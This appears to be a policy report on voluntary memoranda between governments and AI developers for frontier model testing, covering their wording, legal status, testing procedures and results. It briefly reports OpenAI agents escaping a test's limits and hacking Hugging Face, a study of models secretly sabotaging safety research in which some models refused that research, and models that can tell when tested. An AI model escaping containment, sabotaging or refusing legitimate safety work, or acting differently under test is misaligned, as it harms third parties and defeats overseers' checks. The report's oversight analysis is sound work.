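# Bilateral agreements as a way to oversee AI without legislation

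## What the agreements are and who has signed them

Several governments that have passed no law on advanced artificial intelligence oversee it through bilateral agreements, which are short signed texts, usually without legal force, between a government and an AI company or between the governments of two countries. On 29 August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, a small testing body in the Department of Commerce, announced two early agreements, memorandums of understanding with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. According to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the announcement from the institute's parent agency, NIST, the institute would receive access to each company's major new models before and after their public release. It would also work with each company on how to evaluate the models' capabilities and risks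 and how to reduce those risks.

A memorandum of understanding is a signed text that records what two parties intend to do, usually with a statement that it is not legally binding. For example, the Australian Government's *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) states that it "does not create any legally binding rights or obligations". A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Pre-release testing means that an outside body tests a model before the public or customers can use it, while the developer can still alter the model or hold it back.

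Oversight here means seeing what a developer has built, judging its risks, and being able to change what happens next. The August 2024 memoranda covered the first through access and the second through joint research and testing, but offered much less on the third. The institute planned to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements, but they did not have to act on it. The Associated Press drew a comparison with car safety in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The US road safety regulator crash-tests cars, publishes the data and then sets national standards that manufacturers must meet, whereas the AI agreements set no binding standards.

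### The two testing bodies

Most of the testing under these agreements falls to two bodies, one British and one American.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The British government announced it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it in February 2025. Its researchers test frontier models, study how well safeguards against misuse work, and track dangerous abilities such as carrying out cyber-attacks.

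The American body has had three names. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute, following a 2023 executive order, and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which Carvao (2025) read as a shift of emphasis from safety to secure innovation. By 12 October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI, and American diplomats now have to use it too, according to DiMolfetta and Heckman's *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across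 all official communications* (2026). This report uses CAISI for the American body in all three periods. Canada's institute has the same initials (Government of Canada, *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*), and Japan and Korea each have an AISI.

CAISI's mandate goes beyond testing American models. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks as making voluntary agreements with developers, conducting unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons, assessing adversaries' AI systems, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News.

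Neither AISI nor CAISI can legally compel a company to do anything, including hand over a model or delay a release if testers find something alarming. The Canadian news outlet The Logic reported in 2024 that AISI had difficulty getting access to models before launch. CAISI had no statute of its own when the House science committee took up a bill to give it one in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

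### Company agreements, institute agreements and pledges

News reports often conflate three kinds of arrangement that work differently. A company agreement is a memorandum or similar document between a government body and one AI developer. An institute agreement is between the AI testing bodies or governments of two countries. A pledge is a list of promises that many companies sign at once.

Pledges came first, and some of them promise more than any memorandum does. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to assess their frontier models for potential harms, to set thresholds at which those harms become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not bring below those thresholds, according to The Logic. The August 2024 announcement contained nothing so strict. But companies judge for themselves whether they have kept such pledges. FedScoop's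 *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* drew a similar contrast, saying the new agreements went deeper than the Biden administration's earlier voluntary commitments because they let a government body review the models. The same gap reappeared in September 2026, when President Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By early November his administration had not said how it would monitor what they did, ABC News reported. Pledges are useful mainly for comparison with agreements that involve a testing body.

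### Who has signed

The table gives the main agreements in order of date. "Company" and "institute" mark the kind of agreement.

| Date | Parties | Kind | Main content on safety and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2024 | UK and US | Institute | Shared approach to evaluating models; at least one joint test |
| 29 August 2024 | US with OpenAI and with Anthropic | Company | Access to major new models before and after release |
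| November 2024 | UK and Singapore | Institute | Cooperation on AI safety |
| 13 February 2025 | UK and Anthropic | Company | Part of a broad text on "AI opportunities" |
| 2025 | UK and Cohere | Company | AI security, alongside public services, talent and defence |
| 2025 | UK and OpenAI | Company | Part of a broad text on "AI opportunities" |
| August 2025 | Canada and Cohere | Company | Mostly government use of AI |
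| 18 September 2025 | US and UK | Institute | One clause on CAISI and AISI in a wider technology deal |
| October 2025 | US and Japan | Institute | One clause on the two institutes in a wider technology deal |
| 29 October 2025 | Japan and Anthropic | Company | Exchange of evaluation methods |
| December 2025 | UK and Google DeepMind | Company | Priority technical access to frontier models for AISI |
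| 5 March 2026 | Australia and Canada | Institute | Exchange of information; joint research |
| 1 April 2026 | Australia and Anthropic | Company | Technical exchanges with Australia's institute |
| 23 April 2026 | Australia and Microsoft | Company | Technical exchanges; research on AI companions |
| 5 May 2026 | US with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Company | Evaluation before and after release |
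| May 2026 | UK and Microsoft | Company | Research on dangerous capabilities and safeguards |
| 25 May 2026 | UK and Australia | Institute | Exchange of information; joint research |
| 29 May 2026 | Japan and OpenAI | Company | Exchange of views on evaluation and cybersecurity |
| 12 June 2026 | Singapore and Microsoft | Company | Joint research; study of how governments get access to models |
| 16 June 2026 | Korea and OpenAI | Company | Exchange of evaluation methods and benchmarks |
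| June 2026 | Korea and Anthropic | Company | Evaluation of model safety in Korean |
| July 2026 | Canada and Korea | Institute | Exchange of information and evaluation methods |

The agreements differ a good deal in what they give a government. The American agreements and the British one with Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, promise access to models most clearly. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the three American agreements of May 2026 and reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) gives AISI "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models, and also covers school tutoring software and automated laboratories.

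Elsewhere the agreements are mostly about exchanging knowledge. The Japan AI Safety Institute's memorandum with Anthropic concerns information and best practices on evaluation methods (*米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました*, 2025), and its later one with OpenAI aims to "explore opportunities for cooperation" (*米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました*, 2026). Korea's institute and OpenAI will share methods and benchmarks and work on evaluations suited to the Korean language, Digital Today reported. The Korean science ministry's agreement with Anthropic goes a little further, since Anthropic (2026) described evaluating the safety of models in Korean together with the Korean institute. Singapore's media and technology regulator and Microsoft have agreed to explore how governments might get access to frontier models for testing, TechNode Global reported, which suggests that access was still unsettled there in June 2026.

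Some agreements have little to do with testing. BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* described Canada's memorandum with Cohere, a Toronto developer, as a plan to transform government operations with AI and to do some research with Canada's safety institute. The Australian Government (2026) gave one short section of its memorandum with Anthropic to safety and more space to productivity, energy, data centres and skills.

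The date of a signature is also a poor guide to when testing starts. According to FedScoop, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and shared the results with its American counterpart. Anthropic's chief executive and the British technology secretary signed a memorandum eight months later (UK government, *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities*, 2025). AISI had also already been working with Google DeepMind for two years, including on model testing, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*. Companies can therefore give access without a published memorandum, and signing one does not guarantee that a government gets access.

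The institute agreements are more alike. Their model is the April 2024 agreement between Britain and the United States, in which the two institutes set out to develop a common approach to evaluation, exchange staff and share information, according to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024). Some later partners had less to contribute. Australia was still setting up its institute when it signed with Britain in May 2026, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). The American technology deals of 2025 fit the model less closely because they also cover quantum computing, nuclear energy or 6G and give the testing bodies only a clause. The deal with Britain, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America*, directs the two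 bodies towards "secure AI innovation".

### Why governments chose agreements

Speed is probably the simplest reason for using agreements, since a memorandum needs two willing parties and no vote. The United States announced its institute in November 2023 and had promises of access from two leading developers within ten months. The three American agreements of May 2026 came a day after reports that the White House was considering closer oversight of new models, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* pointed out. The executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review of models before wider release. Agreements are also easier to revise than statutes, and NIST said that CAISI's agreements allowed for the flexibility "required to rapidly respond to continued AI advancements".

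In 2024 there was also no settled procedure for deciding whether a model was too dangerous to release, and the British and American institutes still had to work out their basic methods. Two years later, Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* still described the company's work with CAISI as an effort to make such testing more systematic and reproducible. A legislature that wanted every model to pass a safety test would have had no agreed test to write into the law. This argument is weaker against a law that only requires companies to hand over models for examination, because such a law needs no pass mark.

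Testing also requires both the developers' understanding of their models and the expertise on weapons and national security that governments have and companies lack, as Microsoft says in the same post. That is a good reason to cooperate, but it does not settle whether cooperation should be optional.

No frontier AI law has majority support in the US Congress, and even a modest bill to establish CAISI in law had only cleared a committee by late June 2026. A lack of votes is a weaker explanation in Britain, where the Labour government won a large majority in July 2024 and still spent 2025 signing memoranda.

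A more likely motive in Britain and Australia is fear of driving companies away. The evidence is indirect, since a government is unlikely to admit this in a memorandum, but the safety clauses appear alongside hopes for investment. In its memorandum with Microsoft, the Australian Government (2026) recorded the company's intention to keep expanding its data centres, on top of a $5 billion investment announced in 2023. A government that wants those data centres has some reason not to start by imposing legal duties. American policy also discourages such duties, since CAISI has been instructed to resist foreign regulation that it considers burdensome.

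These reasons explain why governments signed, but not how much oversight the agreements provide. The institute that signed the first American memoranda has since changed its name twice and now answers to a different president, which raises the question of durability, or whether an arrangement keeps working when governments, companies or their interests change. Transparency concerns what outsiders can learn about the models tested and the results. Accountability concerns who must answer, and to whom, if the testing is poor or somebody ignores its findings. Because the parties often state that their agreements are not binding, there is also a question of enforceability, or whether anyone can impose consequences on a party that breaches one, in court or by other means.

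## What a memorandum commits each side to

The wording of these agreements matters before any question of courts or penalties, because nobody can enforce a promise that is too vague to break. Five published company agreements are short enough to read clause by clause: Britain's 2025 memoranda with Anthropic, Cohere, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Australia's April 2026 memorandum with Anthropic. The British party is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was AISI's parent department at the time.

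### From "will provide" to "may include"

An outsider can check a promise if the text identifies who will do what, and for whom. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025), for example, Cohere "will provide fellows with access to their latest state-of-the-art models". The fellows are researchers on two government programmes, one for specialists in other fields who want to use AI and one for AI researchers from overseas. A fellow who asked for access and got none would know that Cohere had not kept its promise. Under the much weaker clause on AISI, joint work on AI security "may include exploring research collaborations" with the institute, which does not commit Cohere even to exploring one.

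DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is tentative nearly throughout. The two sides "will collaborate to improve understanding of capabilities and security risks", which "may include" expanding OpenAI's existing partnership with AISI and developing a new programme for sharing technical information. Neither side is committed to either of these steps. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called the agreement "very thin on detail" in the week it was signed, according to Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government’s OpenAI deal*.

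DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) has one sentence on safety: the parties "will continue their research collaboration" through Anthropic's partnership with AISI. Despite the firm wording, the collaboration was already under way, and almost any joint research would satisfy the commitment.

In the Australian Government's (2026) memorandum with Anthropic, the parties "intend to cooperate and align efforts" on a list of items. The main safety clause is one of these items, "technical exchanges and collaborations" with safety institutions, and has no verb of its own. The firmest wording is that Anthropic "will align its Australian operations" with the government's expectations for companies that build data centres.

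The table sorts the wording of all five texts from strongest to weakest.

| Wording | Who, and about what | What would break the promise |
|---|---|---|
| "will provide", "will receive" | Cohere: models for research fellows. Google DeepMind: science tools for British researchers | Refusing access |
| "providing" | Google DeepMind: frontier models for AISI | Refusing all access; anything less is arguable |
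| "will align" | Anthropic: Australian operations and data centre expectations | Operations that depart from the expectations |
| "will continue", "will deepen" | Anthropic and Google DeepMind: research or information exchange with AISI | Stopping altogether |
| "will explore", "will seek to" | Google DeepMind: AI tools for government and for English schools | Probably nothing short of ignoring the subject |
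| "may include", "may offer" | OpenAI: information sharing with AISI. Cohere: research with AISI | Nothing |

On a generous count, four promises in the five texts describe an act that someone could check: Cohere's promise of access for fellows, Anthropic's promise on data centres, and Google DeepMind's two promises of access. Only one of these promises gives a model to government testers. This is less surprising if the memoranda are mainly a tool of industrial policy. In *Government Departments*, an answer to a parliamentary question, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) listed the chipmaker Nvidia alongside these four companies as a partner in Britain's AI memoranda.

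### The Google DeepMind memorandum

Google DeepMind's memorandum of December 2025 is the most developed of the five, and the only one in which a company commits to giving AISI access to its models. According to the UK government text, there will be joint research on safety and security, "with Google DeepMind providing AISI with priority technical access to its frontier models".

That phrase is vague. "Priority" implies that AISI comes ahead of somebody, perhaps ordinary customers or other governments, but the text does not identify them. "Technical access" could mean anything from an ordinary account with higher usage limits to a copy of the model with its safeguards switched off. The difference matters a great deal to a tester who wants to know what the model can do. The memorandum does not define "frontier models" or mention release dates, so Google could arguably comply by giving AISI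 a model on the day the public gets it.

The clause on science is more precise. British researchers "will receive priority access" to the company's latest scientific tools, and the text lists four by name, including the genetics model AlphaGenome and the weather model WeatherNext.

Google DeepMind also agrees to an "enhanced technical information exchange" with AISI, covering signs of accelerating AI progress, economic effects and emerging security risks. This could be valuable to a government, since some of that information exists only inside the company. But the text sets no minimum for how much information they exchange or how often.

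The memorandum took effect on the date of the last signature and runs for 36 months, to about December 2028, while the other four texts have no end date. It is "voluntary, not legally binding", and does not affect any binding agreement the parties already have or may make later. DSIT intends to follow the normal procurement rules, and taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" Google when it competes for government work. Neither side makes a financial commitment. These clauses matter because the memorandum also raises the possibility of a "Gemini for Government" offer, and a government that buys from a company while testing its models has a possible conflict of interest.

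The memorandum uses "shall", its strictest word, only twice, both times in the data clause. The parties must handle shared data in line with privacy law, and they must not process personal data between them without a separate data-sharing agreement. These are largely duties that the companies and the government would have anyway.

Suppose AISI found, a week before launch, that a new Google model gave real help to someone building a biological weapon. The memorandum would not require Google to fix the fault, delay the launch or explain a decision to go ahead. Nor does it require Google to give AISI access to the model in the first place, or to allow a minimum time for testing. It has no procedure for settling disputes over AISI's methods, and no clause requiring Google to give notice before ending the arrangement.

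The other four texts have the same gaps, and none of the five includes a duty to report accidents. That omission became pressing in July 2026, when several OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that September, Onwurah asked Narayan what reporting requirements existed for such incidents and whether the government still thought voluntary commitments sufficient.

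### Why these texts are not contracts

The vagueness of a memorandum is at least partly deliberate. Courts in England, Australia and the United States broadly look for three things before they treat a promise as a contract: an intention to be legally bound, terms certain enough to apply, and something of value from each side in exchange (known as "consideration").

The parties state that they do not intend to be legally bound. All four British texts are "voluntary, not legally binding", and the Australian one is "not intended to have legal effect". A judge would normally treat this wording as decisive, since governments and large companies have their own lawyers and are free to make arrangements that no court will enforce.

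Even without the disclaimers, the promises would be hard to enforce because they are vague. To find a breach, a judge has to know what the promise required, and there is no way to tell how much exploring would satisfy a promise to explore. Google's promise of access comes closest to being certain enough to enforce, but a judge would still have to decide which models it covers, when access is due and what form it takes. Courts are reluctant to supply terms that the parties left out.

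The governments have also been careful about what they give in return. According to Narayan (2025), in *OpenAI*, another parliamentary answer, the OpenAI memorandum grants no access to public data and commits the government to no spending. The Australian Government ruled out preferential treatment for Anthropic in procurement, grants and regulatory decisions. Each side could still have made some promises in exchange for the other's, but the promises that remain are mostly statements of intent.

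Both sides have reasons to keep the memorandum non-binding, although this leaves the government with no remedy if access stops. A minister who promised a company business in return for access to its models would in effect have picked a supplier without competitive bidding. A company that owed a government early access might face a legal claim whenever its launch schedule changed.

The companies remain subject to ordinary law. Narayan pointed out in the same answer that Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, keeps its powers to investigate and enforce. Those powers come from statute and would exist without any memorandum.

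### A binding alternative in American law

A government that wants firmer terms can use an existing type of agreement. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, a federal laboratory may sign a cooperative research and development agreement with a company, a university or another outside party. Both sides can contribute staff, facilities, equipment or intellectual property, but only the outside party can contribute money. These contributions go towards "specified research or development efforts" that fit the laboratory's mission.

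This would suit model testing rather well. A developer would supply the model and some engineers, and the government would supply testers and secure facilities. The word "specified" means the parties have to define the work, so a promise to explore possible collaborations would not be enough.

The statute addresses a developer's most obvious worry, losing its secrets. The government may not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains from the company. The laboratory's director may also shield the results of the joint work for up to five years, including from freedom-of-information requests, if they would have counted as a trade secret had they come from the company. The agency can allow up to 30 years in total if the information, for example on nuclear technology, could reasonably need that long to reach the market.

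Breach also has consequences, at least for inventions. A company can obtain an exclusive licence to an invention that a government employee makes during the work, but the government keeps the right to use it. In exceptional circumstances, the government can require the company to license the invention to others, such as when a health or safety need is unmet or the company has broken a promise to manufacture in the United States. The company can appeal and go to court. The five memoranda contain no comparable provisions.

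No company has to sign a cooperative research agreement, and the statute does not require a developer to delay a release or act on a test result, so the parties would have to add those requirements to the agreement. It might also leave the public knowing less, because the government's duty of secrecy would be at least as binding as the company's duty to cooperate. Still, such agreements already combine legal obligations with confidentiality. Official review need not be slow, since an agency head who wants the chance to veto an agreement has 30 days to do so.

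### What is known of the American agreements

It is unclear whether CAISI uses this instrument. NIST runs federal laboratories and could presumably sign such agreements, but it gave no legal basis in its announcements of August 2024 and May 2026. No American agreement with a company appears to be public in full.

Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the original memoranda with the two companies as not legally binding. NIST reported in May 2026 that the parties had renegotiated them to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, but did not say what had changed. NIST called the new documents with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI only "agreements", so they could be memoranda or firmer commitments.

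Most of what NIST has disclosed describes what happens under the agreements rather than what they require. The agreements "enable" evaluation before and after release, and they support testing in classified settings. Developers "frequently provide" models with reduced or removed safeguards, but that wording doesn't show whether they have to. NIST's reference to "voluntary product improvements" suggests that a company is free to ignore CAISI's findings.

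Even so, the American agreements look stronger than the British ones in one respect. Testing is their main subject, and according to NIST, the 2024 memoranda set up a framework for access to "major new models" before release. None of the five published British texts mentions testing before release. Without the wording of the American memoranda, however, an outsider cannot tell whether they use "will" or "may" for that access. The administration has been more open about the voluntary safety pact of September 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that President Trump published the pact on the day of a White House meeting with the industry, with the signatures of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia.

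### What the British memoranda have produced

Vague wording would matter less if the parties did useful things anyway. The British evidence on this is mixed.

Valliance, an AI consultancy, sent DSIT a freedom-of-information request about the OpenAI memorandum. Its questions covered the government's priorities for the partnership, the number of projects past the experimental stage, and the likely timing of any public benefit (Lagonsin, 2026, *UK OpenAI deal yields no trials after seven months*). More than seven months after the memorandum was signed, the department replied that it had "not undertaken any trials under the memorandum of understanding for OpenAI" (quoted in UKTN, *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU*).

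The reply covers only one department's trials of AI under the memorandum, so it supports a narrower claim than the headlines made. It doesn't cover AISI's research with OpenAI, which began before the memorandum. Valliance also has a commercial interest in faster AI adoption.

An MP had asked the government whether it had agreed "specific, measurable deliverables" with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Narayan (2026, *Artificial Intelligence*), answering for the government in Parliament in March 2026, named none and pointed to work in progress. Anthropic was developing an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, and OpenAI was working with the Ministry of Justice. Narayan also said that AISI helped to find vulnerabilities in the companies' models, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had each dealt with dozens before release.

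A separate memorandum covers OpenAI's work with the Ministry of Justice, according to Computer Weekly's *Ministry of Justice’s OpenAI deal paves way to sovereign AI*. OpenAI's *The next chapter for UK sovereign AI* announced it in October 2025 as "a new agreement" for the ministry's civil servants to use ChatGPT. OpenAI presented it as building on the July memorandum, which may well have helped to bring it about. But the July text mentions justice only as one of several areas that the collaboration "may include", and the ministry could presumably have arranged access to ChatGPT without that memorandum.

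The Anthropic memorandum is a better argument for loose wording. In February 2025 the two sides were only "collaborating to explore" how AI might help people find government information online. Thirteen months later Anthropic was building a tool to do it. Google DeepMind's memorandum was too new to judge in early 2026. In *DeepMind*, Baroness Lloyd (2026) told the House of Lords in February that many of its commitments were still in their "early phases". She had also been asked who would oversee access to government datasets, but did not say.

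Strictly speaking, none of this keeps or breaks a memorandum. DSIT and OpenAI could run no trials and still honour their memorandum, because neither promised any. The most important safety result, the discovery of dozens of vulnerabilities, came from AISI's working relationships with the two companies, and both memoranda refer to those relationships as already existing.

### The case for loose wording

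A memorandum may not need tight wording if the serious work happens under other arrangements. Google DeepMind's memorandum allows for "existing or future binding agreements", and Anthropic's Australian one allows for "separate arrangements to support specific areas of collaboration". Microsoft made its British agreement of May 2026 with AISI itself, and described practical work that included testing its frontier models and assessing their safeguards.

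None of the five texts has a clause to protect a company's trade secrets or to keep an unreleased model secure. A developer would be reckless to hand over its most valuable software without such protection, so confidential access agreements very probably exist wherever AISI tests unreleased models. If so, ministers and chief executives sign the memorandum as a public statement, and lawyers and engineers settle the details in the confidential agreements.

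Loosely worded memorandums are also quick to sign, because neither side has to argue about liability or set a timetable for products that do not exist yet. They adapt easily too. Google DeepMind's memorandum runs for three years, and a list of models or tests in it would probably have been out of date within a year.

These are good reasons to keep technical detail out of a public text, but weaker reasons to leave out every obligation. A memorandum could require a company to give AISI each new frontier model a fixed number of days before release, and to answer serious findings in writing, without naming any model or test. Such terms would not go out of date quickly or reveal trade secrets. The real obstacle is probably that a company might refuse to sign them.

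Confidential agreements do not help Parliament or the public, who cannot see whether the private terms are firmer than the published ones. If the private terms resemble those of a cooperative research agreement, Britain has more oversight than its memoranda suggest, but they may provide only for access that a company can withdraw whenever it likes.

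## How a model is tested under an agreement, and what tests have found

The access terms between testers and developers are private, but both sides have described the testing in some detail. A developer tells the testing body that a new model is coming and gives it access. Government experts test the model and report their findings to the developer, who decides what to change and when to release it. A test can fail at any of these steps, usually because the developer did not give enough access or there was too little time.

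### From notice to release

A developer can avoid testing by not offering the model. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of approved partners. AISI did not get the model before launch, although comparable American organisations did, according to a Financial Times report summarised in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The Financial Times described this as the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before release. Anthropic gave no public explanation, and the decision did not break any promise in its British memorandum.

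When a developer does cooperate, the kind of access it gives matters as much as when it gives it. Companies normally release a model behind classifiers, which are filters that detect and block dangerous requests. A tester who can't get hacking help through the classifiers learns that they work, but not what the model could do for someone who got round them or stole the model. Developers therefore often give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, as NIST reported in May 2026. AISI also switches off the developers' classifiers in its hacking tests. For joint security work in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic gave it non-public software tools and details of their safeguards, according to UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

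Most people will use the model with its safeguards on. When tested without them, it may do alarming things that the classifiers would block in practice. A tester therefore needs both versions, one to measure the model's abilities and one to find out how well the safeguards contain them.

The testers then need enough time. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before letting Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, work more widely as an agent inside the company. But Anthropic acknowledged that the most worrying behaviour emerged only once its own staff were using the model under monitoring. The company was most concerned about long tasks on networked computers, which are hard to reproduce in a short test. A government tester with a few days would have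 the same difficulty, and would know the model less well.

Testers may also see a different version of a model from the one customers get, because developers can keep training and adjusting it until launch. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues examined a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Testing a snapshot lets evaluators start early, but somebody has to check that the findings still hold for the finished model.

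Finally, the developer receives the results. Late findings are less useful because a company that has already set a launch date may have time to adjust a filter but not to retrain the model.

### The pre-release review of June 2026

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created a second American route, alongside CAISI's agreements. It deals mainly with hacking. Two months earlier Anthropic had previewed a model that, by the company's account, had found thousands of software vulnerabilities, as SiliconANGLE (2026) recounted. The order's text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design the review. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, were to lead the work. On paper, a model goes through it as follows:

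1. The developer asks the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials measure the model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark, and the director of the NSA decides whether it is above the threshold.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose which partners get the model early.

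The review is partly a safety test and partly a way to give defenders a head start, which is why it includes trusted partners. A model that finds security holes in software can help banks and power companies close them if they get the model before criminals do. Another part of the order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

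The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, not to the public, so the government could see a model well before the public does if the partners then use it for several months. The order says "up to" 30 days, so a developer that handed over a model for two days would still comply. A developer that planned no early release to partners would have no clear date to count from.

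The length of the window was in dispute until shortly before the signing. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14. Trump cancelled a signing event planned for 21 May because he disliked the earlier text. According to PBS, he told reporters he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. He later signed a version with a shorter window, without a ceremony.

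The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) pointed out that an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body such as NIST, makes the final decision on which models are covered. NIST is only consulted, and BGR says the May draft did not give the commerce secretary even that role. There are good reasons for this choice, since the NSA knows a great deal about hacking and developers cannot easily train a model to do well on a secret benchmark. But outsiders cannot check whether the threshold is sensible, and officials have also kept the finished framework secret.

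The threshold also concerns only hacking. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone make a biological weapon would not be covered, and its testing would depend on CAISI's agreements. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, another law firm's analysis, describes the order as adding classified evaluation by national security agencies to those agreements. CAISI's agreements already supported classified testing, so the larger change is that the security agencies now lead.

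The order contains no penalty for staying out, and the developer keeps control of the release date. It also states that nothing in the section on the review authorises a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for new models. That clause limits what officials can do under this order, but not their powers under other laws. In the same month, for example, the US government temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models. Congress could also still require a licence. WilmerHale expects that the voluntary terms could spread into government purchasing rules and contracts, which would make them harder for some companies to ignore.

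### What the tests have found

The early results are mostly of historical interest. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, comparing them with earlier models on hacking, biology and software development. Around then, the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, a report on the institute's April 2026 test of a far more capable model.

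AISI tested Mythos Preview in two ways. One was capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. No model could solve AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025, but Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time. These challenges test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack on a company requires dozens of steps in the right order.

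For the second test, AISI therefore built a cyber range called "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that a model can attack. A full attack takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

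AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended business systems once it had access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, because nobody was defending the simulated network and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The test may also have understated what an attacker could do with the model. AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) while performance was still improving, so an attacker with more money or patience might have done better.

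A month later AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. With so few attempts, a change from three successes to six could easily be luck. Stronger evidence of improvement is that the new version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had got stuck in the office computers that lead to the industrial equipment. A government relying on the April result would have underestimated the model within weeks. According to The Decoder, AISI was also running out of hard tests and had begun building ranges with active defences.

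Souly and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would secretly sabotage safety research when used as coding assistants inside an AI company. They confirmed no case of sabotage, although the Opus 4.5 snapshot and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused to take part in such research. This is reassuring about those models in those tests, but weaker evidence about models that can tell when someone is testing them.

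CAISI has published less. It reported more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, which shows that the American agreements lead to regular testing. But NIST did not say how many of these took place before release, or how many found a serious problem.

There is better evidence that testing leads to repairs. In 2025, CAISI and AISI worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find security weaknesses in their systems, and both companies then described concrete improvements, according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). The British technology minister also reported dozens of fixes before release. These accounts come from the testers, the companies and a minister, all of whom want the arrangement to look useful, and they don't include the number of flaws the companies left unfixed. Still, the claim that the companies fixed many flaws is plausible, because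 they have an interest in fixing security holes that others find in their systems.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 one of AISI's tests led to attacks on real people. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. It gave the models open internet access, partly so they could download tools as a human attacker would, and turned off the developers' classifiers. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, this was standard practice for its hacking tests.

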